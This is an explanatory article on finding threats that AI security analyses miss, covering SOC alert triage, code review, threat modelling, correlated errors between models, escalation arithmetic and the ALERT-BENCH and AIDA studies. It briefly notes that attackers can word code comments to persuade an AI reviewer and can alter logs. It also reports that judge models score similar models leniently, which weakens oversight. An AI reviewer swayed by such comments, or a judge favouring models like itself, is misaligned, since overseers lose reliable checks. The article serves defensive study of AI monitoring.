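# Checking AI security analyses against independent evidence to find missed threats

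## What a missed threat is and what can reveal it

An AI security analysis is a language model's judgement about whether some activity, piece of code or system design is dangerous. People and rule-based tools used to make these judgements, and organisations now give part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as log searches, and act on the results. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents, whose tasks range from finding flaws in source code to responding to intrusions. An analysis can produce a false positive, where it labels something harmless as a threat, or a false negative, also called a missed threat, where it labels a real threat as harmless, ranks it too low or does not mention it. Finding missed threats takes independent evidence, meaning evidence whose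 errors have different causes from those of the analysis.

Alert triage is the most routine of these judgements. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack, using detection tools that raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a fourteen-month field study in the SOC of a large university, analysts review each alert, gather evidence from security tools and logs, decide whether the activity is benign or needs escalation to a deeper investigation, and record the result. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave this job to AI agents, using recorded logs in which the attacks were known. In one scenario, an attacker requested a series of guessed web addresses to find out which existed, and one request raised an alert.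 The agent searched the logs for that exact address. Because the attacker had requested it only once, the search returned only the original alert, and all three of the system's reasoning components dismissed it.

In code review, the model reads source code to find vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) ran three models on code from their employer, Airbnb, that contained confirmed vulnerabilities. One file had an unsafe call that turned YAML, a text format for structured data, into Java objects without restricting the objects' types, so an attacker could write YAML that ran their own code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 opened this file three times and reported nothing, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged the call.

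A threat model is a structured list of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) catalogues 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules by which AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf, and compares the catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, an AI threat-modelling tool. Five runs of the tool, one for each way of deploying the protocol, produced 124 threat scenarios. Sixteen of the 48 threats could not be derived from any of these scenarios, including four of the seven in which the audit trail fails to show who was responsible for a payment. Two outside annotators, after settling one disagreement, accepted all sixteen as valid and distinct. A second run per deployment might have produced some of them, since the output of such tools varies.

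### Why a miss leaves no trace

When a false positive is escalated, someone investigates it, finds nothing and can record that the analysis was wrong. Nobody receives a dismissed alert, so a wrong dismissal can go unnoticed. In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model judged an automated detector's alerts and closed about 90% of the false positives, as intended. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose displayed events included part of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detector had caught, 12 to 17 had no open alert left and dropped out of the analysts' queue, where the only visible change would have been fewer alerts.

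A clean code review is just as uninformative. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, points out that a report with no findings usually looks the same whether the code is clean, the model misjudged it, the vulnerable code never reached the model, or the finding got lost afterwards. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for AI reviewers but concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure about a change will typically say so, whereas a model may silently approve it.

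Missed threats come to light late, when an outside researcher reports the flaw or an intruder uses it. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, which is a long time to wait for feedback on a triage decision. Missed attacks are also a recurring worry in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 SOC practitioners. Escalating everything doesn't solve the problem. *CORTEX* gives the example of the breach at the retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that were lost in the noise.

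### Not collected, not retrieved, or misread

An analysis can miss a threat because nobody recorded the evidence, because the analysis did not fetch a record that existed, or because the model had the record and drew the wrong conclusion. The verdict alone does not show which of these failures occurred. Nie and colleagues point out more generally that final success on a task does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully.

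A missed threat is hardest to find when nobody collected the evidence of it. In one scenario in *Beyond the Mandate*, a payment platform serves many merchants and signs every request under its own name. If one merchant obtains a payment credential that belongs to a competitor's customer, the log shows that the platform issued a credential but not who got it, so rereading the log cannot expose the theft. The missing evidence can also lie outside the security systems. Tsegai and colleagues note that some events stay ambiguous until somebody establishes whether the activity was approved maintenance, and the search tools in their experiment gave no access to change records. An additional sensor, a document from the engineers, or a staged attack can reveal such a gap. In a staged attack, the testers know what they did and can look for it in the logs.

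Retrieval failures are better documented. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* received at most 25 events per alert, even when the detector had gathered more. Tsegai and colleagues counted 602 missed attacks across five common ways of organising an AI investigation. In 211 of these attacks, the agent dismissed the alert without retrieving any records. An empty search result shows only that one query matched nothing. Evron examined 12 open-source tools that wrap a language model in software that selects files and filters results. Six of them discarded a test file Evron had built before its code reached the model, five without any notice in their output.

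In threat modelling, the unretrieved record is usually a document that nobody supplied. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested their AI tool, ThreMoLIA, on a deliberately vulnerable banking application with 63 known flaws. Given only a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's parts and the data that passes between them, the tool covered 46 flaws. It covered 54 when given some project documentation as well, and 52 when given more. Merging the results of those two runs raised coverage to 58. Documentation helped, but adding more did not always improve coverage, and part of the gain from merging may come from having two attempts.

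To find a retrieval failure, a reviewer needs a log of the agent's searches, a list of the files a tool skipped, or a new, wider search by someone else. A second opinion based on the same limited evidence won't expose the failure, as in the web-address case, where three components agreed.

A misreading, on the other hand, can be caught by anyone who reads the same record differently. The YAML case is a misreading, since the file was open and the model passed over it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also describe Sonnet 4.6 finding a permission check on a neighbouring function without verifying that the check covered the path in question. Another model, a scanner with a rule for the dangerous call, or a test that runs the code could each have caught one of these errors.

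Failing to fetch evidence and misreading it are hard to separate in practice. Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model in the Airbnb study, opened no files on 12 of 40 code changes. The log records these as retrieval failures, but the model apparently skipped the files because it hastily judged the changes harmless. When a different task required it to survey the whole repository, it found 37% of the known vulnerabilities instead of 18%. The two tasks used different cases and instructions, so the wider search may not account for all of the difference.

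### Four sources of evidence and their blind spots

Telemetry consists of the records systems keep of their own activity, such as logins, processes and network connections. A SOC usually gathers it in a searchable SIEM (security information and event management system). Telemetry is the only one of the four sources that shows what happened, and it covers every hour of the day. It contains nothing about flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and little about intent. Of the 225 attack alerts in the main sample of Tsegai and colleagues, three came from log lines that were identical to a harmless line after the timestamp and process number were masked. Identifying those three as attacks required evidence from the surrounding activity or from outside the logs.

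Engineering documents supply information that telemetry lacks, such as which systems may communicate, what an account is for, and which changes the team approved and for when. But they describe what was intended, which may differ from what is running. One failure Evron lists, without tracing it to a particular tool, is concluding that code is safe because a specification or README describes a control, when no one has checked that the running code enforces it. Checking an analysis against documents can therefore cause a missed threat.

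Other security tools, such as rule-based code scanners, apply the same test to every line, but they find only what someone programmed them to find. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say pattern-matching tools fall short on authorisation logic and interactions between services. In the banking application of Adamov and colleagues, the conventional Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI customer-support feature. Tools can also miss the same threats as an AI analysis built on top of them, because many scanning engines let a comment in the code silence a warning. Combining tools that work differently helps. *Beyond the Mandate* describes a scanner with three layers, one that checks source code, one that compares specifications across the parties to a payment and one that probes a running test system. For each layer, there was at least one threat that it found in all five runs and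 the other two never found, although this was on the researchers' own test system.

Experts draw on knowledge that nobody has written down. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts, and found the tools particularly poor at producing the threats that experts name. But expert reference models also contain omissions, and experts disagree with one another, so Adamov and colleagues chose an application with known flaws as their yardstick. Experts are also too scarce to read every dismissed alert carefully.

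### Three senses of independence

A check can be independent in what it observes. A network sensor and a laptop log record the same intrusion by different means, so a fault in one need not affect the other. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) shows why this matters, although its example is a false positive rather than a missed threat. More than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to find fault, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a cryptographic flaw. Their agreement added no new observation, and a single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

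Reasoning is independent when a different person or system, prone to different errors, interprets the evidence. This independence is easy to overestimate. *ThreatForest* (2026), which uses language models to score threat models that a language model wrote, warns that the scoring and writing models can share blind spots. *The End of Code Review* raises the same concern about using one family of models to both write and review code. A model that reviews its own decision within the same conversation has hardly any independence. In experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, one such self-review step corrected 16 wrong decisions and overturned 79 right ones.

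An attacker may also be able to influence the check. Whoever writes the code also writes its comments, and can word them to persuade an AI reviewer that nothing is wrong. An intruder who controls a machine may be able to alter the logs stored on it. Records held on separate equipment, or a tester's own notes, are harder for an attacker to alter.

A check may have one of these properties and lack the others. If a second model from another company reads the same log, it adds different reasoning but no new observation, and a log doctored by an intruder will mislead both models. Giving the original model a separate network record adds a new observation, but the model may repeat its earlier reasoning errors. A second check adds less the more often it fails on the same cases as the first.

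### Measuring misses

Suppose an AI system triages 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are attacks. The base rate, the share of real threats among all items, is 0.5%. The system escalates 500 alerts and dismisses 9,500, and 10 of the dismissed alerts are attacks. A confusion matrix is a table that compares verdicts like these with the correct answers.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
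| Attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 460 | 9,490 | 9,950 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the system missed, 10 / 50, or 20%, so recall is 80%. Accuracy and negative predictive value are still high. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (40 + 9,490) / 10,000, or 95.3%. Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that are harmless, 9,490 / 9,500, or 99.9%.

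A system can miss every threat and still have high accuracy. One that dismisses all 10,000 alerts has a false-negative rate of 100%, but it is correct for 9,950 of them, so its accuracy and negative predictive value are both 99.5%. Its accuracy is higher than that of the system in the table.

Negative predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. In the main sample of Tsegai and colleagues, about 18% of the alerts were attacks. At that base rate, the invented system's negative predictive value would fall from 99.9% to about 95.6%, even if it still missed 20% of attacks and wrongly flagged harmless alerts at the same rate as before. A high value from a SOC where attacks are rare may therefore reflect little more than their rarity.

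A working SOC cannot fill in this table. It knows that it investigated 500 alerts and that 40 were attacks, which gives the system's precision, 8%, but it does not know about the other 10 of the 50 attacks. To calculate a false-negative rate, researchers need ground truth, the correct answers against which to score the analysis. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, and Adamov and colleagues used an application deliberately built with flaws. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used vulnerabilities found in production code by bug bounty researchers, hired penetration testers and the company's own engineers. These flaws are real, but they include only those that somebody eventually noticed. The measured recall therefore leaves out any vulnerability that the AI and all of these people overlooked.

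## The arithmetic of combining evidence and deciding when to escalate

Escalation pays when the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its price. Let p be the probability that an item is a real threat, C_review the cost of reviewing it, C_miss the damage from a threat that nobody stops, and m the reviewer's own miss rate. Dismissing the item costs p × C_miss on average. Escalating it costs C_review, plus p × m × C_miss because the reviewer may miss the threat too. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

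p(1 − m)C_miss > C_review,

that is, when p is above C_review / ((1 − m)C_miss).

Suppose a review costs $50 and a missed threat costs $100,000. If the reviewer never errs, escalating an alert is worth the cost whenever the chance of a real threat is above 0.05%. An analyst who is 99% sure that an alert is harmless should still escalate it, because a 1% chance of losing $100,000 costs $1,000 on average, twenty times the price of the review.

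A worse reviewer raises the threshold for escalation, because they catch fewer of the threats sent for review. The threshold is one in 1,600 if the reviewer misses 20% of threats, one in 1,000 if they miss half, and one in 200 if they miss 90%.

C_miss includes only the damage that a correct review would have prevented. If another control would stop the intruder an hour later, C_miss is the damage done in that hour. C_miss also differs between systems, so a single threshold for all alerts will be wrong for most of them. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 1% for a test machine whose loss would cost $5,000 and 0.005% for a payroll server whose loss would cost $1,000,000.

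The triage system in the earlier example left 10 attacks among 9,500 dismissed alerts, or one in 950. Reviewing all 9,500 would cost $475,000. A reviewer who misses 20% of attacks would find eight of the 10 and prevent $800,000 of damage, more than the cost of the review. If the reviewer misses 60%, the review would prevent only $400,000 of damage and lose money. Few teams have the staff for 9,500 extra reviews in any case, so a second check that takes less staff time is attractive.

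### Agreement before dismissal or before escalation

Suppose a second check examines the same 10,000 alerts with the same 20% miss rate and the same number of false alarms as the first, and the two checks' errors are independent. If the team escalates an alert when either check flags it, an attack gets through only when both checks miss it, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks. If the team escalates only when both checks flag the alert, it catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of attacks and misses the other 36%.

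Escalating an alert when either check flags it is the same as dismissing it only when both checks clear it. Requiring several sources to agree before dismissing an alert therefore lowers the miss rate, while requiring them to agree before escalating raises it. A policy that "two sources must confirm every verdict" is ambiguous until it specifies what happens to an alert when the sources disagree.

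More checks widen the gap between escalating on any flag and escalating only when every check flags. With three independent checks, the first rule misses 0.8% of attacks and the second misses 48.8%. A majority vote misses 10.4%, because it gives wrong dismissals and wrong escalations the same weight.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, tested an agreement rule by showing ten openly available language models Linux kernel code from before and after official security fixes. The rule, which flagged code only when 70% of the models agreed, caught 179 of the vulnerable versions, fewer than each of seven models caught alone. It did better on the fixed versions, correctly clearing 136. The model with the most detections, Llama3-8b, caught 286 vulnerable versions but cleared only 17 fixed ones, so it was calling nearly everything vulnerable. Only two models recognised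 one denial-of-service flaw in file-system code, and the agreement rule discarded their finding. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably agree on more of these flaws, but any rule of this kind discards findings that only a minority of models make.

In the invented SOC, escalating on either flag raises false alarms from 460 with a single check to 899, while requiring both flags cuts them to 21. Compared with a single check, the either-flag rule adds 447 reviews at a cost of $22,350 and catches eight more attacks, or about $2,800 per extra attack caught. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) analyse this rule for intrusion detectors and point out that each added detector can only increase the share of attacks caught, but also brings false alarms, running costs and extra load on the system.

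The false alarms can also make the analysts less accurate. Suppose they miss 10% of attacks when they review 500 alerts and 30% when they have to hurry through 947. They would find 36 of the 40 attacks that a single check escalates, but only about 34 of the 48 that the either-flag rule escalates, so adding the second check would increase the number of missed attacks.

### When both checks miss the same attacks

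The 4% figure assumes that an attack missed by one check is no harder than average for the other. The coefficient φ measures how far this is from the truth. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes, here whether each check misses an attack. It equals 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same attacks. If m now stands for the miss rate of each check, the share of attacks that both miss is

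m² + φm(1 − m).

If two checks each miss a fraction m of threats, both miss the same threat with probability m² when their misses are independent and m when their misses coincide completely. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is m² + φm(1 − m), where φ is the correlation between the misses. With m = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, the rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% expected under independence.

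| Rule | Attacks missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 9,950) |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10 | 460 |
| Escalate if either flags, φ = 0 | 2 | 899 |
| Escalate if either flags, φ = 0.5 | 6 | 899 |
| Escalate only if both flag, φ = 0 | 18 | 21 |
| Escalate only if both flag, φ = 0.5 | 14 | 21 |

The table treats false alarms as independent throughout. Correlation halves the benefit of the either-flag rule, from eight extra attacks caught to four, and reduces the harm of requiring both flags. As φ approaches 1, both rules approach 10 misses, the same as a single check.

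Correlation also makes a clean result from both checks weaker evidence that an alert is harmless. If the checks are independent, two attacks remain among the roughly 9,050 alerts that both have cleared, or one in 4,500. If φ is 0.5, six remain, or one in 1,500. With a reviewer who misses 20% of threats, the escalation threshold is one in 1,600, so the team should dismiss the cleared alerts if the checks are independent but send them for review if φ is 0.5.

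The reviewer's miss rate needs a similar correction. If a reviewer misses 20% of all attacks and those misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the reviewer misses 12 in 20, or 60%, of the attacks that the AI dismissed. This raises the threshold for dismissed alerts to one in 800, so reviewing all 9,500 of them is no longer worthwhile.

Two checks can be correlated without ever influencing each other. Littlewood and Strigini write θA(x) and θB(x) for the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a particular attack x, and QA and QB for their average miss rates. Even if the detectors fail independently on each particular attack, the probability that both miss the next one is

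QA × QB + cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, cov, is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and 20% are hard, and each detector misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each detector then misses 20% of attacks overall, and 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, of attacks get past both.

The covariance can also be negative. If A and B are each weak on a different fifth of the attacks, they still miss 20% each, but both miss only 1.75%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because average miss rates don't show which detectors complement each other.

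### Evidence from separately written programs

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with a trusted reference program's.

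Of the 27 programs, 23 were each correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake. They caution that their result concerns one small program. Some proponents of N-version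 programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 language models and tested the 48 programs that passed a similar entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

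Taking the majority output of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of individual failures, and the other two programs in a trio could usually outvote it. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct for a fault that two of the three programs share.

### How often language models share errors

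Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random choice would give 33%) and 42% of the time on the other (random choice would give 13%). Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. An organisation that picks the two strongest models may therefore get a pair whose errors are highly correlated.

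These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of φ. For a real threat, the only wrong verdict is "harmless", so two models that both miss it always agree. The important quantity for triage is therefore how often both fail.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the average φ between their errors was 0.39. It was 0.35 and 0.33 on two other sets of questions. If two security checks each missed 20% of attacks and their errors had a φ of 0.39, about 10% of attacks would get past both, compared with 4% if the errors were independent.

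The same study converts φ into a number of effective votes. A panel of k models with average correlation φ has the statistical weight of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent models, which is about 2.2 for the nine models. No panel with this correlation could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent models, however many it had. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. φ also covers errors of every kind, so the correlation of missed threats alone could be higher or lower.

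Choosing models by how they behave may reduce the overlap in their errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar 38 models were by compressing each pair's answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts that share patterns compress better. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance. The average fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Similarity in the meaning of the answers had almost no predictive value. The study did not test whether combining dissimilar models improves a system.

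Sending an item from one model to another has the same weakness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models used as graders repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper kind of model, and escalating from one to the other brought only small gains. A reviewing model may also be too lenient towards models similar to itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judge models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

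The overlap is far from complete. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models classified some code correctly that the others got wrong, even though two of the five were the same model at different stages of training. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. The majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because nobody could tell which model was right. In triage, a team that escalates whenever any model objects doesn't have to decide which model is right, but it does have to review the cases it escalates.

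### Abstention and calibrated confidence

An AI that can only answer "threat" or "harmless" has to guess when the evidence is weak, unless it is also allowed to abstain and pass the item on. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for abstaining in work on character-recognition machines, published in 1957 and 1970. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for abstaining, the machine should answer only when the probability of its preferred answer is at least 1 − d. At d = 0.1, it should abstain whenever it is less than 90% sure.

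Security verdicts have unequal costs, so the rule needs two thresholds. Suppose the AI can dismiss an alert, pass it to a person, or disconnect the machine, and that disconnecting a harmless machine costs $2,000. With the earlier costs and a perfect reviewer, the AI should dismiss the alert below a threat probability of 0.05%, disconnect the machine above 97.5%, and pass the alert to a person in between. If the reviewer misses 20% of threats, the upper threshold falls to about 9%, because above that point the missed attacks would cost more than the needless disconnections. This assumes that disconnecting the machine stops the attack.

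These thresholds work only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, so that about 1% of the alerts it rates as 1% likely to be attacks are attacks. Calibration matters most near the threshold. At these costs, dismissing an alert requires 99.95% confidence that it is harmless, so an AI that reports 99.95% but is right 99.5% of the time underestimates the risk tenfold. Detecting such an error takes a lot of data, because if the 99.95% is accurate, 2,000 alerts at that level will contain only one attack on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none.

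An AI's confidence must be calibrated and must also separate attacks from harmless activity. An AI that assigns every alert the base rate of 0.5% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one alert from another, and under the $50 and $100,000 costs it would escalate all of them. Confidence must also be calibrated for each type of alert, since overconfidence about stolen passwords and excessive caution about malware can cancel out in the average.

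Calibration can also fail when an AI moves from a test to a working SOC. About 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main sample were attacks, compared with 0.5% in the invented SOC. If attacks and harmless alerts otherwise looked the same in both places, an alert correctly rated at 1% in the test would have only about a 0.02% chance of being an attack in the SOC. Using the unadjusted score would lead to an unjustified escalation. Moving from a low attack rate to a high one is more dangerous, because an AI calibrated in a quiet month will underestimate the risk during an attack campaign.

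Agreement between models is a poor measure of how likely they are to be right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas a calculation that assumed independent votes gave 99.99%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions with high confidence. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and the excess of shared errors was not statistically significant.

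### Guessed costs, unknown probabilities and adaptive attackers

The threshold depends on what a missed attack will cost, which no organisation knows in advance. With a $50 review and a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.5% if a miss costs $10,000 and 0.005% if it costs $1,000,000. Littlewood and Strigini concede that such parameters are often educated guesses, but argue that probability models still help to compare designs because some conclusions hold over a wide range of values. For example, escalating on either flag never misses more attacks than requiring both, whatever the miss rates and however correlated the misses are.

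The probability p is harder to obtain than the costs. Thoroughly reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts can estimate the average p, but not the p of a particular alert. Taking p from the AI that judged the alert is circular, since an AI that misreads an attack as harmless will also assign it a low probability. A threshold on that probability can catch an error only when the AI was unsure of its verdict. Information from outside the AI's analysis, such as the importance of the affected machine or the past record of that type of alert, gives some protection against confident errors.

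Finally, attackers choose which attacks to send. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a weakness may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. In the example of two detectors with a shared weakness, raising the proportion of hard attacks from 20% to 60% raises joint misses from 13% to about 38%, although neither detector has changed. If every attack is hard, joint misses reach 64%. When the detectors have different weaknesses, no mixture of the known attack types pushes joint misses above 4%, so to do better the attacker has to find a new type that both miss.

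## Experiments that let AI investigators search recorded logs

With logs of a staged attack, researchers can test an AI investigator on realistic material and still know the correct verdict on every alert. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, on such logs. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts as they would on live systems. They labeled an alert as an attack if it matched an annotated attack event and as harmless otherwise. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 were attacks.

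The AI received one alert at a time, without the label or any supporting evidence. It could look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and check which machine an identifier belonged to. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert and give a reason. The test software recorded every query and result, so the researchers could later see what each verdict was based on.

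The experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five common arrangements. Some of the counts below are calculated from the rates the paper reports.

| Arrangement | How the model works | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | One pass with up to three tool calls | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Each result guides the next search, up to five calls | 116 | 15 |
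| Self-Consistency | Majority vote of three ReAct investigations | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions and revises | 158 | 69 |

The best arrangement missed 40.4% of the attacks, and the worst missed 70.2%. Extra computation did not reduce misses. CoVe used about 33,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per alert and missed 67 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, which used about 5,000. A majority vote over several ReAct investigations was unlikely to help, because voting reduces misses only if each investigation misses fewer than half of the attacks.

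All five arrangements missed the same 26 attacks, whereas about nine such attacks would be expected if their misses were independent. Escalating whenever any of the five objected would have cut the miss rate to 12%, but it would have produced 143 false alarms and required five investigations per alert. The model could therefore detect most of the attacks that individual arrangements missed, and the records of each investigation give some idea of what went wrong.

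### Empty searches and wrong dismissals

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. On harmless alerts, the dismissal rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether the searches found anything.

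Across the five arrangements, the agents made 1,148 dismissals without having retrieved any records, and 937 of them were correct. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals and 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as a random alert.

An empty search result can be good evidence of absence if the search covered everything it needed to cover. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how language models reason about missing records, accepts a negative answer only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. For example, complete logs for yesterday can't settle whether an account logged in from abroad last week, and neither can complete logs for another account. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for writing rules that govern companies' AI agents, distinguishes a lookup that found nothing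 from one that failed and one that returned outdated data. If a required item is missing, the agent must abstain or escalate and name the item.

None of the five arrangements in ALERT-BENCH checked whether its searches had covered enough. An agent could search for the wrong term or over too short a period, find nothing and close the alert.

ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt overall largely because it more often retrieved nothing. On the 120 attack alerts where both retrieved something, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. The link between empty searches and missed attacks could also arise because some attacks leave few traces, which would make them harder both to search for and to recognise. But a later system built by the same researchers retrieved at least one record for every attack in the sample, so records existed for all of them.

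Experiments outside security give some support to a causal reading. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers filtered web search results to remove documents that supported the correct answer. Every model then did worse than it had with no search, so fruitless searching had led the models away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that tool-using agents reacted more to a person's claim about a missing record than to the absence of the record alone. Agents that give so little weight to missing evidence are unlikely to look for it.

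### Reviewing a verdict in the same conversation

Self-Refine and CoVe review each verdict in the conversation that produced it, with the earlier reasoning still visible. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones. CoVe did worse, correcting 25 and overturning 132.

Self-Refine's review mostly turned dismissals into escalations, but for the wrong alerts. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, and missed attacks still rose from 109 to 115. In 74 of its 95 reversals, the agent reversed its decision without retrieving any new records. CoVe's review withdrew 79 escalations, and its missed attacks rose from 104 to 158.

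The agents did not investigate harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody would look at a dismissed alert again. The number of tool calls before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Part of this gap is expected, because finding a suspicious record is a reason to escalate. Still, no arrangement had a rule requiring more evidence for a dismissal.

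### AIDA, step by step

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among three language-model roles and one piece of ordinary software. In one of the paper's examples of how they interact, the alert reports a successful login to a mail server by a user named rebecca.blake, from an address inside the organisation's network. The login is harmless.

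The first role, the Strategist, decides what to look for and sends each request to the Executor, which is ordinary software. The Executor runs the search, retries it if it fails, and writes the result to a ledger where entries can be added but never changed. The Executor also records whether the search returned records, matched nothing or failed, so a failed search cannot later be mistaken for one that matched nothing. In the example, the ledger shows seven successful logins from the same address in three minutes.

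After at most five tool calls, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the entries that support it, which gives the next role a fixed claim to examine. Here it classifies the alert as an attack with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins look scripted and are too close together for a person.

That role, the Adversary, sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing. In this case it objects strongly, because no logins failed, no logins came from outside the network, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern.

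The Judge then weighs both sides against the ledger. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate the alert, and either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to dismiss it. Dismissal has the stricter requirement because of the arithmetic given earlier. If important evidence is missing, the Judge can order another round, up to three. In the example, it decides that the login history is complete enough and dismisses the alert.

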